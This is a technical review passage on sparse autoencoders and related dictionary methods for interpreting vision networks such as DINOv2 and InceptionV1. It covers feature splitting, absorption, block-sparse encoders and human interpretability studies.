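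The largest vision example is the dictionary of 32,000 atoms that Fel, Wang and colleagues learned from DINOv2. To find out which atoms matter for which tasks, they trained linear probes on DINOv2's activations for three tasks and rewrote each probe in terms of the dictionary. A probe with weights w gives an activation a the score a·w. Since a ≈ zD, this score is approximately a sum over atoms, where each atom contributes its coefficient times its dot product with w. The three tasks used largely different atoms.

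Classification drew on a wide range of atoms, including unusual ones that the researchers call "Elsewhere" features. For a given class, such a feature is active everywhere in the image except on the object. It disappears when the object is removed, so it isn't a background detector. The researchers interpret it as a form of negation (the object is present, but not in this patch), but say it may just be evidence about the object that the network has spread to other patches. Either way, a heat map of the feature would highlight the grass around a rabbit, and a viewer would conclude that the feature detects grass.

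Segmentation, the task of dividing an image into objects and regions, relied on border features, and all 50 of the most important atoms followed object outlines. For depth estimation, the researchers altered images to remove particular cues, for example by blurring away shadows, and checked which coefficients changed. The atoms formed three groups, which responded to converging lines, to shadows and soft lighting, and to transitions between fine and coarse texture. DINOv2 had learned these cues without any 3D data.

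A search through single neurons would probably have found few of these features. The researchers gave each atom a Hoyer score, which is 1 if all its weight lies on one neuron and 0 if the weight is spread evenly over all 768. The scores were far from 1. This is partly a result of the method, which required every atom to be a weighted average of 128,000 cluster centres that stood in for the real activations. An average of dense vectors will hardly ever point along a single coordinate.

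Stronger evidence for directions comes from editing a network's outputs. CLIP and similar models map images and captions into one space, but the image vectors and caption vectors occupy separate regions of it, a separation called the modality gap. Earlier work had traced most of the difference between the average image vector and the average caption vector to a few neurons, each a single coordinate of the space. Removing those coordinates hurt performance and left the gap large. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) instead removed the SAE atoms that are active only for images or only for text, which closed the gap without harming performance. On the paper's measure of how much the removal disturbs the model, where 0 is ideal, five of the six models scored between −0.006 and 0.021, and the smallest CLIP model did worse,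 at 0.125.

This required a modified SAE with a small extra penalty for atoms that respond differently to an image and its caption. An ordinary SAE reconstructed the activations about as well but found a different set of atoms.

### Why the DINOv2 researchers moved away from directions

Fel, Wang and colleagues used the linear representation hypothesis as a working baseline, but found reasons to doubt it in their own dictionary. Three atoms are active almost everywhere at low strength and encode position in the image, so the code isn't entirely sparse. The atoms overlap more than a near-orthogonal set would, and atoms that serve the same task tend to cluster together. The dictionary also contains pairs of opposite atoms that look like the two ends of a single axis. An SAE whose coefficients can't be negative needs two atoms to represent such an axis. Finally, the patch vectors of a single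 image form a smooth, low-dimensional cloud, even with the effect of position removed.

They therefore proposed what they call the Minkowski representation hypothesis. In a *convex mixture*, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The hypothesis holds that an activation is a sum of several such mixtures, each over its own set of landmark vectors, or archetypes:

a ≈ (mixture of animals) + (mixture of colours) + (mixture of textures) + …

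A patch of a brown rabbit would be close to "rabbit" in the first set, "brown" in the second and "fluffy" in the third. Under the linear hypothesis, a feature's coefficient has no upper limit, so doubling the rabbit coefficient always represents a stronger presence of "rabbit". Under the new hypothesis, a mixture can be at most 100% rabbit, and moving past that point leaves the region where the network's activations lie.

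The argument for the hypothesis starts from self-attention. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the patches, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the layer sums the heads' outputs after a linear map. The result is therefore a sum of convex mixtures. This is correct but does not establish the hypothesis, which requires landmarks such as "rabbit" to be fixed, while the vectors a head mixes change with every image. The MLPs and the running total also contribute to the activation, and they don't average anything.

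Measuring the archetypes is also a problem, because no amount of data could determine them uniquely. If we add a vector to every animal archetype and subtract the same vector from every colour archetype, every activation stays the same, because each set of weights adds up to 1. The researchers present this as a working hypothesis with preliminary support, and it doesn't yet have an extraction method as practical as an SAE.

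### How single atoms cut a curve into pieces

Orientation illustrates the problem with continuous properties. Suppose a layer stores the orientation θ of a curve as the point (cos θ, sin θ), so that turning the curve through 360 degrees moves the activation once around a circle. These two numbers describe every orientation exactly. If a TopK SAE can use only one atom at a time, the best it can do is space its atoms evenly around the circle, with each atom representing the orientations closest to it.

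| Atoms on the circle | Slice per atom | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 18% |
| 8 | 45° | 5.0% |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.3% |
| 32 | 11.25° | 0.3% |

Every extra atom reduces the error, so the SAE keeps cutting slices until it runs out of atoms. The number of slices depends only on how many atoms the SAE has, and nothing in the layer changes at the boundary between two slices. Each slice still looks like a good feature. For example, its top images might all show curves at about 45 degrees, and a person would label it without hesitation.

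Allowing more active atoms doesn't reliably solve this. With two active at a time, three atoms set 120 degrees apart would reproduce the whole circle exactly, since every point on it is a positive mixture of its two nearest atoms. But every curve would then need two active atoms, and a limit on active atoms favors a dictionary that represents the curve with one and uses the other for something else in the image.

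A smooth curve or surface of this kind, inside the space of activations, is called a *manifold*. In their 2026 paper *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Usha Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of a few points, each on its own low-dimensional manifold. Their model separates which manifolds are involved from the position on each one, while an SAE does not distinguish the two. Only the choice of manifolds needs to be sparse, because an image contains few of all possible properties, but a curve in the image may have any orientation.

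### Blocks of directions

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built dictionary methods called *block-sparse featurizers* for this model. A block is a group of b atoms that switch on and off together. The reconstruction is still a weighted sum of atoms, but these methods limit the number of active blocks instead of active atoms. An SAE is the special case b = 1.

For each activation, the basic version works as follows:

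1. A linear encoder computes b coefficients for every block. They may be negative.
2. The method measures the length of each block's list of coefficients (the square root of the sum of their squares).
3. It keeps the k blocks with the greatest length, with all their coefficients, and sets the others to zero.
4. The decoder multiplies the remaining coefficients by their atoms and adds up the results.

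Suppose b = 2 and k = 1, and the encoder returns (0.6, 0.8) for a curve block and (0.1, −0.2) for a texture block. Their lengths are 1 and 0.22, so only the curve block is kept. Its length measures how strongly a curve is present, and its direction in the plane, about 53 degrees, gives the curve's orientation. If the curve turns by 180 degrees, the coefficients become (−0.6, −0.8), but the length is still 1, so the same block stays active. A ReLU would set both of these negative coefficients to zero, which is why these methods don't use one.

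Of the other two versions, one makes the atoms within a block perpendicular and reuses the dictionary as the encoder, and the other subtracts a fixed amount from every block's length and drops the blocks that reach zero. In all three versions, the axes inside a block are arbitrary, because rotating them changes neither the lengths nor the reconstruction. To display a block, the researchers therefore apply PCA to its contributions and colour each patch by the first three components. Patches with the same colour lie at about the same place on the manifold.

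On artificial data made by summing circles, spheres, doughnut shapes and single directions, a single block recovered its manifold with an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.53 for a TopK SAE and a best possible score of 0.99. The test favours blocks because the data follow the model that the method assumes, and because the scoring credits only one unit per manifold. An SAE that spreads a circle over ten atoms will score badly even if the ten together reconstruct it well.

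The true features in real activations are unknown, and reconstruction error can't identify the right block size because larger blocks always reduce it. The researchers instead counted the bits needed to describe an activation of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, to a given accuracy. These bits name the active units, list their coefficients and correct the remaining error, and the total also includes a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary. Blocks save the most bits in naming the active units. Picking 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while picking 30 separate atoms out of 3,000 takes about 239. Larger blocks also need more coefficients, so there is a block size that gives the shortest description. With an error of 20% allowed, blocks gave shorter descriptions than an SAE at every dictionary size and sparsity tested, and the shortest came from blocks of two to four atoms.

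Blocks also seem to use only the dimensions they need. With 16 atoms available, the average block used about three dimensions. The researchers measured this by the stable rank, which is the total squared size of a block's codes divided by their squared size along the strongest direction. Stable rank tends to undercount dimensions. For example, a block with variances of 4, 1 and 1 along three axes uses three dimensions but has a stable rank of 1.5.

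### What the blocks recovered

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 give the clearest result. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, and together the neurons leave gaps. SAE atoms fill most of these gaps, but each atom also covers only a narrow range. A single block of 16 atoms stays active across all 360 degrees and so represents the whole family of curve detectors.

The path inside the block was more complicated than the circle in the example above. As the curve makes one full turn, one part of the code goes around a circle once, a second part goes around twice and a third part three times. These parts account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance. The second part repeats every 180 degrees, so it encodes orientation but is the same for a curve and for that curve turned upside down. This would explain why some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees, as researchers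 noticed in 2020.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the large number of curve features is an artefact of the SAE, not a property of the network. This is convincing for SAE atoms but less so for neurons. The neurons also divide orientation into narrow ranges, but they are part of the network itself, and the next layer has a separate weight for each one. A block describes what the curve neurons encode as a population, which is compatible with each neuron having its own narrow function.

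In DINOv3, one block represents a continuous range from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets. Another tracks lighting: when the researchers rendered twelve 3D models under a moving artificial sun, the length of the block's code followed the true brightness of the scene. Blocks also detected single ImageNet classes better than SAE atoms did, and their heat maps were smoother. The researchers could steer the image generator SDXL along manifolds they found in it.

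One weakness is that a block may combine features that don't belong together. The researcher fixes b in advance, the same for every block, and the method lowers its error by using all the space in each one. Two unrelated features that often appear in the same images could therefore share a block, just as the sparsest code in the earlier example merged ears and whiskers into a cat's face. A continuum between cabbage and cauliflower seems natural because they are varieties of one species, but someone counting vegetables would say that the block has merged two features.

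### What each unit means for counting features

The orientation of curves in InceptionV1 is one property with one degree of freedom. How many features it amounts to depends on the unit.

| Unit | Features for curve orientation | What sets the number |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | one per curve neuron | the network's width and training |
| Single direction | one per slice | the size and sparsity of the dictionary |
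| Block | one | the size and number of blocks |

Counting neurons has the advantage that the researcher can't change the answer by adjusting a setting, but the answer mostly reflects the size of the network. In Cammarata's retrained networks, a small one had a single car neuron and a large one had several, and both recognised cars. The count also depends on how the researcher treats neurons with more than one meaning. Cammarata would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one unit with grouped meanings, while someone who counts poles or meanings separately would get a larger number from the same network.

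Counting each direction as one feature probably gives too high a total when a property is continuous or has two opposite ends, and it can give too low a total when one atom merges several things. The 32,000 atoms of the DINOv2 dictionary include opposite pairs, and each pair is arguably one feature. The 10,000 features in the complexity study of ResNet50 are also single directions, so a property such as orientation or roundness could be split among many of them, each covering part of its range. Any average over the whole set would then count that property many times.

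Blocks reduce this kind of double counting, but the researcher must also choose their size. Grouping a dictionary of 32,768 atoms in fours gives 8,192 features, while grouping it in sixteens gives 2,048. With convex mixtures, the researcher would have to choose whether to count "animal" once or count every archetype in it.

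## How do dictionary size, sparsity and encoder design change the features found?

A researcher who represents features as single directions still has to choose how many atoms the dictionary has, how many can be active at once, and how the encoder selects them. These choices change which features are found, even though the network stays the same. Much of the evidence comes from artificial data, because that is the only case where the true features are known.

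### Larger dictionaries split features

In the earlier example, a larger dictionary replaced the grass atom with atoms for mown lawn and tall grass. This is called *feature splitting*. A dog atom might likewise split into atoms for labradors, poodles and terriers.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting in SAEs trained on language models. They predicted a word's first letter from the single best coefficient, then from the best two, and scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of a detector's hits that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Adding the second coefficient barely changed F1 for the letter N but raised it sharply for L, which suggests that two atoms divide the L words between them. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

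*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains why dictionaries learn separate atoms for combinations of features. Suppose a network stores "dog" as (1, 0) and "labrador" as (0, 1), so a photograph of a labrador gives the activation (1, 1). A dictionary with those two atoms needs a coefficient of 1 for each, so the L1 penalty is 2. A single atom pointing at (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the same activation with a coefficient of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41. As long as the dictionary has spare atoms, giving each combination its own atom lowers the loss.

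This continues until every activation lies on a ray of its own atom, meaning a line that starts at the bias b and runs outwards. Activations that differ only in strength share a ray and therefore an atom. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 atoms on points arranged in a cross, and the dictionary used only four atoms, one per arm. Real activations don't fall on a handful of rays, so the penalty λ sets the stopping point. Once every reconstruction is within a distance λ of its activation, another atom no longer helps. The final number of features therefore depends partly on λ, which the researcher chooses.

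The same analysis may account for the pairs of opposite atoms in the DINOv2 dictionary. For a property that varies along one axis, the best dictionary uses a single atom if the property is at its minimum in more than half of the inputs, and two opposite atoms otherwise. (These results describe ideal dictionary learning with an L1 penalty. A real encoder may fall short of it.)

### Absorption leaves holes in a feature

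In *absorption*, a general feature stays in the dictionary but stops firing whenever a more specific one is active. In a language model, an atom for words that start with S may fail to fire on "short" because "short" has its own atom. The visual equivalent is a dog atom that fires on every dog except labradors.

In the example above, a labrador atom that points at (0.71, 0.71) already contains the dog direction. Leaving the dog atom off therefore gives the same reconstruction with one fewer active atom. But anyone who uses the dog atom to find dogs will miss the labradors, and they can't tell this from the atom's top images, which all show dogs.

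In *A is for Absorption*, wider and sparser SAEs showed more feature absorption. Dorrell proves the stronger result that an optimal dictionary never contains an atom that fires only when another one does. Such a dictionary can't have one atom for all dogs and another for labradors, so it must either split "dog" into narrower atoms or have a "dog" atom that doesn't fire on labradors. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of atoms in an SAE trained on the language model GPT-2 small and found no violations on the kind of text used for training, although some pairs broke the rule on French, German and computer code. The lack of nested features in a dictionary is therefore no evidence that the network lacks them.

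Tang and colleagues use "absorption" more broadly, for any atom that responds to two or more features when each appears alone. This definition includes the earlier case of an atom stuck halfway between two unrelated features, which has a different cause.

### Small dictionaries hedge

A dictionary with too few atoms can mix features that often occur together into one atom, which is called *hedging*. Suppose a dictionary has an atom for cows but none for grass, and 60% of the cow photographs contain grass. If the atom contains only the cow direction, the missing grass adds an average squared error of 0.6 to each cow photograph. Adding 0.6 parts grass to the atom reduces that error to 0.24. The atom now represents a cow with some grass, but a person who sees its top images would call it a cow.

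Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, produced hedging with two artificial features. The second was present in 20% of inputs that contained the first and in 10% of the others. An SAE that was too narrow for both mixed them when the L1 penalty was weak (0.001), but not when it was stronger (0.1). An SAE with enough atoms for both learned them correctly despite the correlation. So a wider dictionary prevents hedging, but it makes splitting and absorption more likely.

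### The number of active atoms

An SAE's L0, the number of features active per input, can also be too high or too low. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18 on artificial data whose true L0 was 11. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned exactly the right features. At 18, the SAE mixed some features together but still learned many correctly. At 5, every atom was affected, because the SAE combined parts of correlated features in the few atoms it could use. It also mixed features that tended not to occur together, with a negative sign. For example, an atom for indoor scenes might include a small negative sky component.

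Nobody knows the true L0 of a vision network, so Mencattini and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with a range of L0 values on DINOv2. Each SAE had 3,072 atoms and was trained on patches from ADE20K, a set of scenes with every pixel labelled as, for example, "grass" or "ceiling". For each label, they found the atom whose active patches matched it best and divided that atom's F1 by the F1 of a linear probe trained on the label. This ratio, the *normalised F1*, is 100 when the atom does as well as the probe.

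| Active atoms per patch | R² | Normalised F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.611 | 58.0 |
| 16 | 0.704 | 57.5 |
| 32 | 0.781 | 56.1 |
| 64 | 0.833 | 52.6 |
| 128 | 0.873 | 48.3 |
| 256 | 0.912 | 48.0 |

Using more active atoms makes reconstruction much better but makes the atoms worse detectors. Some of this decline probably comes from the scoring, which counts any coefficient above zero as firing. An atom that responds weakly to many patches is therefore penalized as much as one that responds strongly to them. The score also uses only images that contain the label, so a grass atom is not penalized for firing on carpets in living rooms.

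Very sparse codes seem to do best in the table, but having too few active atoms seems to do the most harm in the artificial data. Both could be true, because a dictionary can have good detectors for ADE20K's roughly 150 labels and still have distorted atoms for everything without a label.

### Choosing a size by description length

Reconstruction error and sparsity can both keep improving as a dictionary grows, so they can't determine what size it should be. Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose picking the dictionary that gives the shortest accurate description of the activations. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues later used this measure, called *description length*, to choose a block size.

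When atoms are selected one at a time, the main drawback of a larger dictionary is that each selection takes more bits. Picking one atom out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and picking one out of 32,000 takes about 15. This increase in size therefore adds about 5 bits for every active atom in every image, including images without dogs. Splitting "dog" into breeds is worthwhile only if it saves more bits than it adds, either because one atom replaces two or because less error remains to be corrected.

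Ayonrinde and Pearce compared dictionaries of different sizes and sparsities on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A dictionary of memorised whole digits is extremely sparse, since one atom can represent an image, but it has to be huge, and new handwriting rarely matches a stored digit. A dictionary of tiny fragments can be small, but it takes many of them to represent each digit. The shortest descriptions came from a dictionary between these extremes, whose atoms were line segments, roughly the parts a person would use to describe a digit.

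They also require that a person be able to understand each feature separately. Absorption violates this requirement because, when the dog atom is inactive, the image may contain no dog or it may contain a labrador, and a person has to check the labrador atom to know which.

Description length is a better guide to dictionary size than sparsity alone, but the best size still depends on how accurate the researcher needs the description to be and how many bits they give each coefficient. The shortest description of a network's activations also may not use the same parts as the network's own computation.

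### What each encoder can separate

The encoder also limits the features. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies an atom's *receptive field*, the set of activations for which it fires. An atom can respond to a single concept only if its receptive field is shaped to contain that concept and exclude the rest.

In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, an atom fires when a weighted sum of the neurons exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a layer stores the density of fog along one direction, with light fog at about 1, medium at 2 and thick at 3. An atom can fire for thick fog alone, or for medium and thick fog together, but no atom can fire for medium fog alone.

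In a TopK SAE, an atom's receptive field depends on the other atoms it competes with. Without a separate bias for each atom, the fields are pyramids that spread out from a common point and separate concepts by angle. TopK activates a fixed number of atoms, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits on artificial clusters of points, where each cluster stood for a concept. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU atoms detected a cluster perfectly (F1 = 1) when a straight line could separate it from the others, but their F1 never exceeded 0.5 when no line could. TopK did fairly poorly on both kinds of cluster. The second test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, while the other SAEs used more atoms for clusters with more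 dimensions.

The researchers then designed an encoder without these two limits, called SpaDE. It works as follows:

1. Each atom has a prototype, a point in the space of activations. The encoder computes the squared distance from the activation to every prototype and multiplies it by −λ, so nearby prototypes get the highest scores.
2. A function called *sparsemax* shifts all the scores by the same amount and sets negative results to zero, choosing the shift so that the results add up to 1. Scores of −0.1, −0.3 and −2 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.
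3. The decoder uses these numbers as the code.

In SpaDE, an atom fires only for activations near its prototype, so one atom could respond to medium fog alone. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish features as directions from features as points. SpaDE treats features as points, since its reconstructions are weighted averages of the atoms, like the convex mixtures proposed for DINOv2.

On DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes, SpaDE's best atoms were the most specific for every class. For four classes, including tench (a fish) and French horn, an atom reached an F1 of 1. This was an easy test for an encoder based on distance. The ten classes are mutually exclusive and look very different, and the dictionaries had only 200 atoms for 768 neurons. Scoring atoms by class penalises an atom that represents water or hands, which may appear in photographs of several classes. The researchers warn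 that SpaDE can learn overly specialised atoms, and they present it as an example of matching the encoder to the data, not as the best SAE.

The geometric argument is sound for single atoms, but a researcher can read several at once. For example, if one ReLU atom is active for medium or thick fog and another only for thick fog, then medium fog is present when the first is active and the second is not. The encoder determines which concepts get their own atom.

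### Picking atoms one at a time

Standard encoders compute all the coefficients in one step, so no coefficient can take account of what another atom has already explained. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced that step with *matching pursuit*. Their SAE encodes an activation as follows:

1. Subtract the bias b from the activation. The result is the first *residual*, the part still to explain.
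2. Take the dot product of the residual with every atom and choose the atom with the largest one.
3. Add that dot product to the atom's coefficient.
4. Subtract the atom, multiplied by the dot product, from the residual.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of steps.

The earlier dictionary has atoms for ears (1, 0), whiskers (0, 1) and a cat's face (0.6, 0.8). With a bias of zero and an activation of (1.2, 2.1), the dot products are 1.2, 2.1 and 2.4, so the first choice is the cat's face. Subtracting 2.4 times that atom leaves a residual of (−0.24, 0.18). The second choice is whiskers, with a coefficient of 0.18, and the reconstruction is (1.44, 2.1). A TopK encoder that used the atoms as its weights would also choose the cat's face and whiskers, but with coefficients of 2.4 and 2.1. It would count the whiskers twice and reconstruct (1.44, 4.02).

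After each subtraction, the residual is orthogonal to the atom just chosen, so the next atom must capture something new. This suits a hierarchy in which "labrador" adds detail orthogonal to "dog", while sibling features such as "labrador" and "poodle" overlap.

Costa and colleagues tested SAEs on 20 artificial features: 11 general ones, three of which had three specific versions each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the general features into the specific ones. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size so that the first atoms must reconstruct the input without the others, kept the two levels separate but distorted the similarities between siblings (specific versions of the same general feature). The matching pursuit SAE recovered both levels when siblings overlapped slightly or moderately, but it too deteriorated with more overlap.

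On four vision networks (DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer), this method reached a higher R² than the other SAEs with the same number of active atoms. Users can also add steps after training, and each step lowers the error or leaves it unchanged, whereas a TopK SAE may get worse when k changes. But the steps have to run one after another. The method also never revises an early choice, so it can miss a better combination of atoms.

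In CLIP, standard SAEs trained on both images and captions mostly found atoms that respond to one or the other, while the matching pursuit SAE found many that respond to both. Costa and colleagues suggest that the first few atoms explain what is specific to images or to text, leaving the shared content for later steps. But their score compares only an atom's average response to images with its average response to captions. An atom that fired equally for pictures of boats and captions about cakes would score as balanced, so the score alone doesn't show that the atoms carry a shared meaning.

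### Using the positions of the patches

In all the SAEs described so far, the loss for an image is a sum over its patches, with no term that connects one patch to another. Shuffling the 256 patch activations of a DINOv2 image, and their codes in the same way, would leave the loss unchanged. A dictionary that covers a lawn with one atom has no advantage over one that alternates two atoms in a chequerboard pattern, provided both reconstruct the lawn equally well. This helps explain why heat maps of SAE features often have holes.

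The *spatial SAE* of Mencattini and colleagues divides each patch's code into two parts, a smooth part for content shared with nearby patches and a local part for whatever changes abruptly, such as an edge or a thin pole. For each patch, it does the following:

1. It looks at up to 12 nearby patches, but not at the patch itself, and combines them by attention into the smooth code.
2. It subtracts the smooth code's reconstruction from the patch's activation.
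3. A second encoder computes the local code from the remainder.
4. The decoder adds the reconstructions from both codes.

The loss adds a penalty on the squared differences between the smooth codes of nearby patches, and an opposite penalty that encourages contrast in the local code. For example, if four patches of grass are in a row and only adjacent patches are compared, one grass atom with coefficients 1, 1, 1, 1 has a smoothness penalty of 0. Two atoms with coefficients 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1 have a penalty of 6. An ordinary SAE's loss would be the same for both codes.

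On artificial images, the spatial SAE recovered the true features better than the ordinary SAE in 288 of 300 matched runs (60 settings with five random seeds each), averaged over four types of SAE. This result is weakened by a difference in inputs, since the spatial SAE received the smooth and local parts of the data separately, while the ordinary SAE received only their sum. In a follow-up with TopK, separate inputs without any spatial penalty were enough to outperform the ordinary SAE in 98–99% of settings. Adding a light penalty improved recovery further in more than 90% of them, so the penalty helps but doesn't account for most of the wins.

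The test on real DINOv2 activations is fairer because the encoder has to find the two parts itself. With TopK and 16 active atoms per patch, the spatial SAE raised normalised F1 from 57.5 to 65.4 but lowered R² from 0.704 to 0.524, mostly because it reproduced fine detail less well. Making an ordinary TopK SAE sparser doesn't have the same effect, since its F1 never exceeded 58.0 at any sparsity in the table above. The improvement also carried over to COCO-Stuff, a second labelled dataset, without further tuning.

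The strength of the smoothing penalty is another setting. In a simpler version of the model, a penalty ten times as strong raised F1 to 71.0 but cut R² to 0.351, and one a hundred times as strong ruined both. The choice of labels also helps this method, because "ceiling" and "grass" cover large connected regions and the penalty rewards atoms that do the same. DINOv2 also has features that follow the outlines of objects, but ADE20K has no labels that match them. The results show that spatial smoothing finds better detectors for labelled regions, but these may not be the network's own features.

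### Why low error can favour the wrong dictionary

In the DINOv2 experiments, better reconstruction often came with worse detectors. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) argues that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. It scores how polysemantic an atom is as one minus the squared cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions of length 1) between the atom and the closest true feature direction. An atom that matches one feature scores 0, and an atom halfway between two perpendicular features scores 0.5. A dictionary's score is the average over its atoms.

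Suppose a dictionary has only two atoms for three features: ears, whiskers and wheels. Out of 100 images, 20 contain both ears and whiskers, 5 contain only ears, 5 contain only whiskers, 30 contain only wheels, and the other 40 contain none. Each missing or wrongly added feature counts as one error.

| The two atoms | Total error | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| ears; wheels | 25 | 0 |
| whiskers; wheels | 25 | 0 |
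| ears; whiskers | 30 | 0 |
| ears and whiskers together; wheels | 10 | 0.25 |

The merged atom is much better, even though ears and whiskers are separate features. In general, merging them is better than leaving out ears if more than half of the images with whiskers also contain ears. A third atom would allow a perfect dictionary with one atom per feature, but only if two atoms can be active at once. If only one can be active, a merged atom is again the best choice for the 20 images that contain both.

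The general theorem is that requiring a less polysemantic dictionary can never reduce the lowest achievable error at a given sparsity, which is true of any extra requirement because it only removes options. The more informative result is that the added error depends on how often features appear together. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello stress that joint occurrence matters here, not correlation. If ears and whiskers each appeared in 60% of images, independently of each other, merging them would still give less error than leaving one out (48 instead of 60 per 100 images). But features that common are hardly sparse. For merging to give less error, more than half of the images with one feature must also contain the other. Two rare features can meet this condition only if they are strongly correlated, so the older explanation in terms of correlation is still a good guide for sparse features.

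They also conclude that making atoms less polysemantic, without more error or more active atoms, requires changing the training data, not the architecture or optimiser. This is too strong for real SAEs, because the proofs assume perpendicular features that are either fully present or absent, and they compare the best possible dictionaries of a given type. Trained SAEs often fall short of the best possible dictionary, so a better encoder can reduce both polysemanticity and error. Matching pursuit seems to be an example, since it recovered the artificial hierarchy more faithfully and also reconstructed activations from real vision networks with less error, although these were separate experiments.

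Reconstruction error still helps show how much a dictionary leaves out. The spatial SAE's atoms are better at detecting labelled regions, but its reconstructions miss 48% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, so its atoms can't be a complete list of what the layer represents. A low error rules out omissions this large, but in the example with ears and whiskers, the dictionary with the lowest error is also the only one that gets the features wrong.

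## How do researchers test whether the features are interpretable and used by the network?

Researchers test separately whether a person can work out what a feature responds to and whether changing the feature changes the network's output. They need both tests because a feature can pass either one and fail the other.

### Asking people where a feature fires

Earlier studies mostly used a multiple-choice test. Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then picked which of two new images activates it strongly. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) showed that people can do better than chance on this test without understanding the unit. The study replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have scored 50%,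 but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably because the weakly activating images helped them rule out an answer. ResNet50 had scored higher than the transformer on the original test, 83% to 80%, but the transformer's score was further above its baseline, by about 26 points compared with 23.

Colin and colleagues' own test has two tasks. In both, a participant first sees a synthetic image that maximises the feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and a heat map for each photograph. In the *localizability* task, the participant clicks where they expect the feature to be in a new photograph. In the *semanticity* task, also called nameability, the participant writes a short description of the feature and rates their confidence from 1 to 5.

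The score for a click depends on the new photograph's heat map. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and let m be the share of pixels below the map's mean value. The score is

s = 0.5 × p / m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise.

For example, suppose 70% of the pixels are below the mean. A click on a pixel with a higher value than 91% of the pixels scores 0.85, and a click on one with a higher value than 35% scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of exactly average value scores 0.5. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks in this example would average 0.4, because 70% of them would land below the mean. Random clicks usually fall further below 0.5 for features that fire in a small area. Yet those features got the best scores, so scoring the mean as 0.5 can't explain the results.

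Researchers score the descriptions on *plausibility* and *agreement*. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and the parts of the nine photographs where the feature is strongest. This similarity averages 0.19 for mismatched descriptions and images. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

The study compared six vision transformers. For each one, the researchers trained a TopK SAE on the last layer and tested the three features that contributed most to classifying each of 559 images, which gave about 5,900 features in total. They analyzed 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed their quality checks.

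| Network | Trained on | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
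| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The last four are *foundation models*, trained on broad data for use in many tasks. All four did worse than ViT-B, the label-trained network of the same size. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with another kind of heat map, ViT-B stayed first, but ViT-S fell below CLIP and DINOv3.

DINOv2 came last on localizability and agreement, yet people were more confident about its features than about any other network's. This suggests that researchers' confidence that they understand a DINOv2 feature is poor evidence that they do, which matters because much of the research on vision dictionaries uses DINOv2.

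The best predictor of a network's scores was how concentrated its features are in the image, which correlated with localizability at 0.91. A feature that fires on a small area gives people a specific place to point to. DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features fire everywhere except on the object, so they would mislead almost anyone.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a network performs, but six networks are too few to establish that. The correlations with classification and segmentation performance ranged from −0.48 to −0.77. None was statistically significant, but all were negative, so there may still be a trade-off. The comparison also depends on the dictionaries, which all used 38 active atoms per patch. If that number suits some networks better than others, the ranking partly measures how well the SAE fits each network.

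### Comparing features with neurons

People find SAE features easier to interpret than neurons in vision transformers too. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), raters marked features and neurons from every layer as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated features well above neurons in every layer. The ratings were lowest in the middle layers, where some features responded to things like the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene.

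An older study tested one family of features under more controlled conditions. Gorton drew artificial curves at many orientations and radii, showed them to InceptionV1, and recorded how strongly each neuron and SAE feature responded, to show that some SAE features fill the gaps among the network's curve neurons. Photographs would have shown this less clearly, because a curve in a photograph comes with a texture, a colour and an object.

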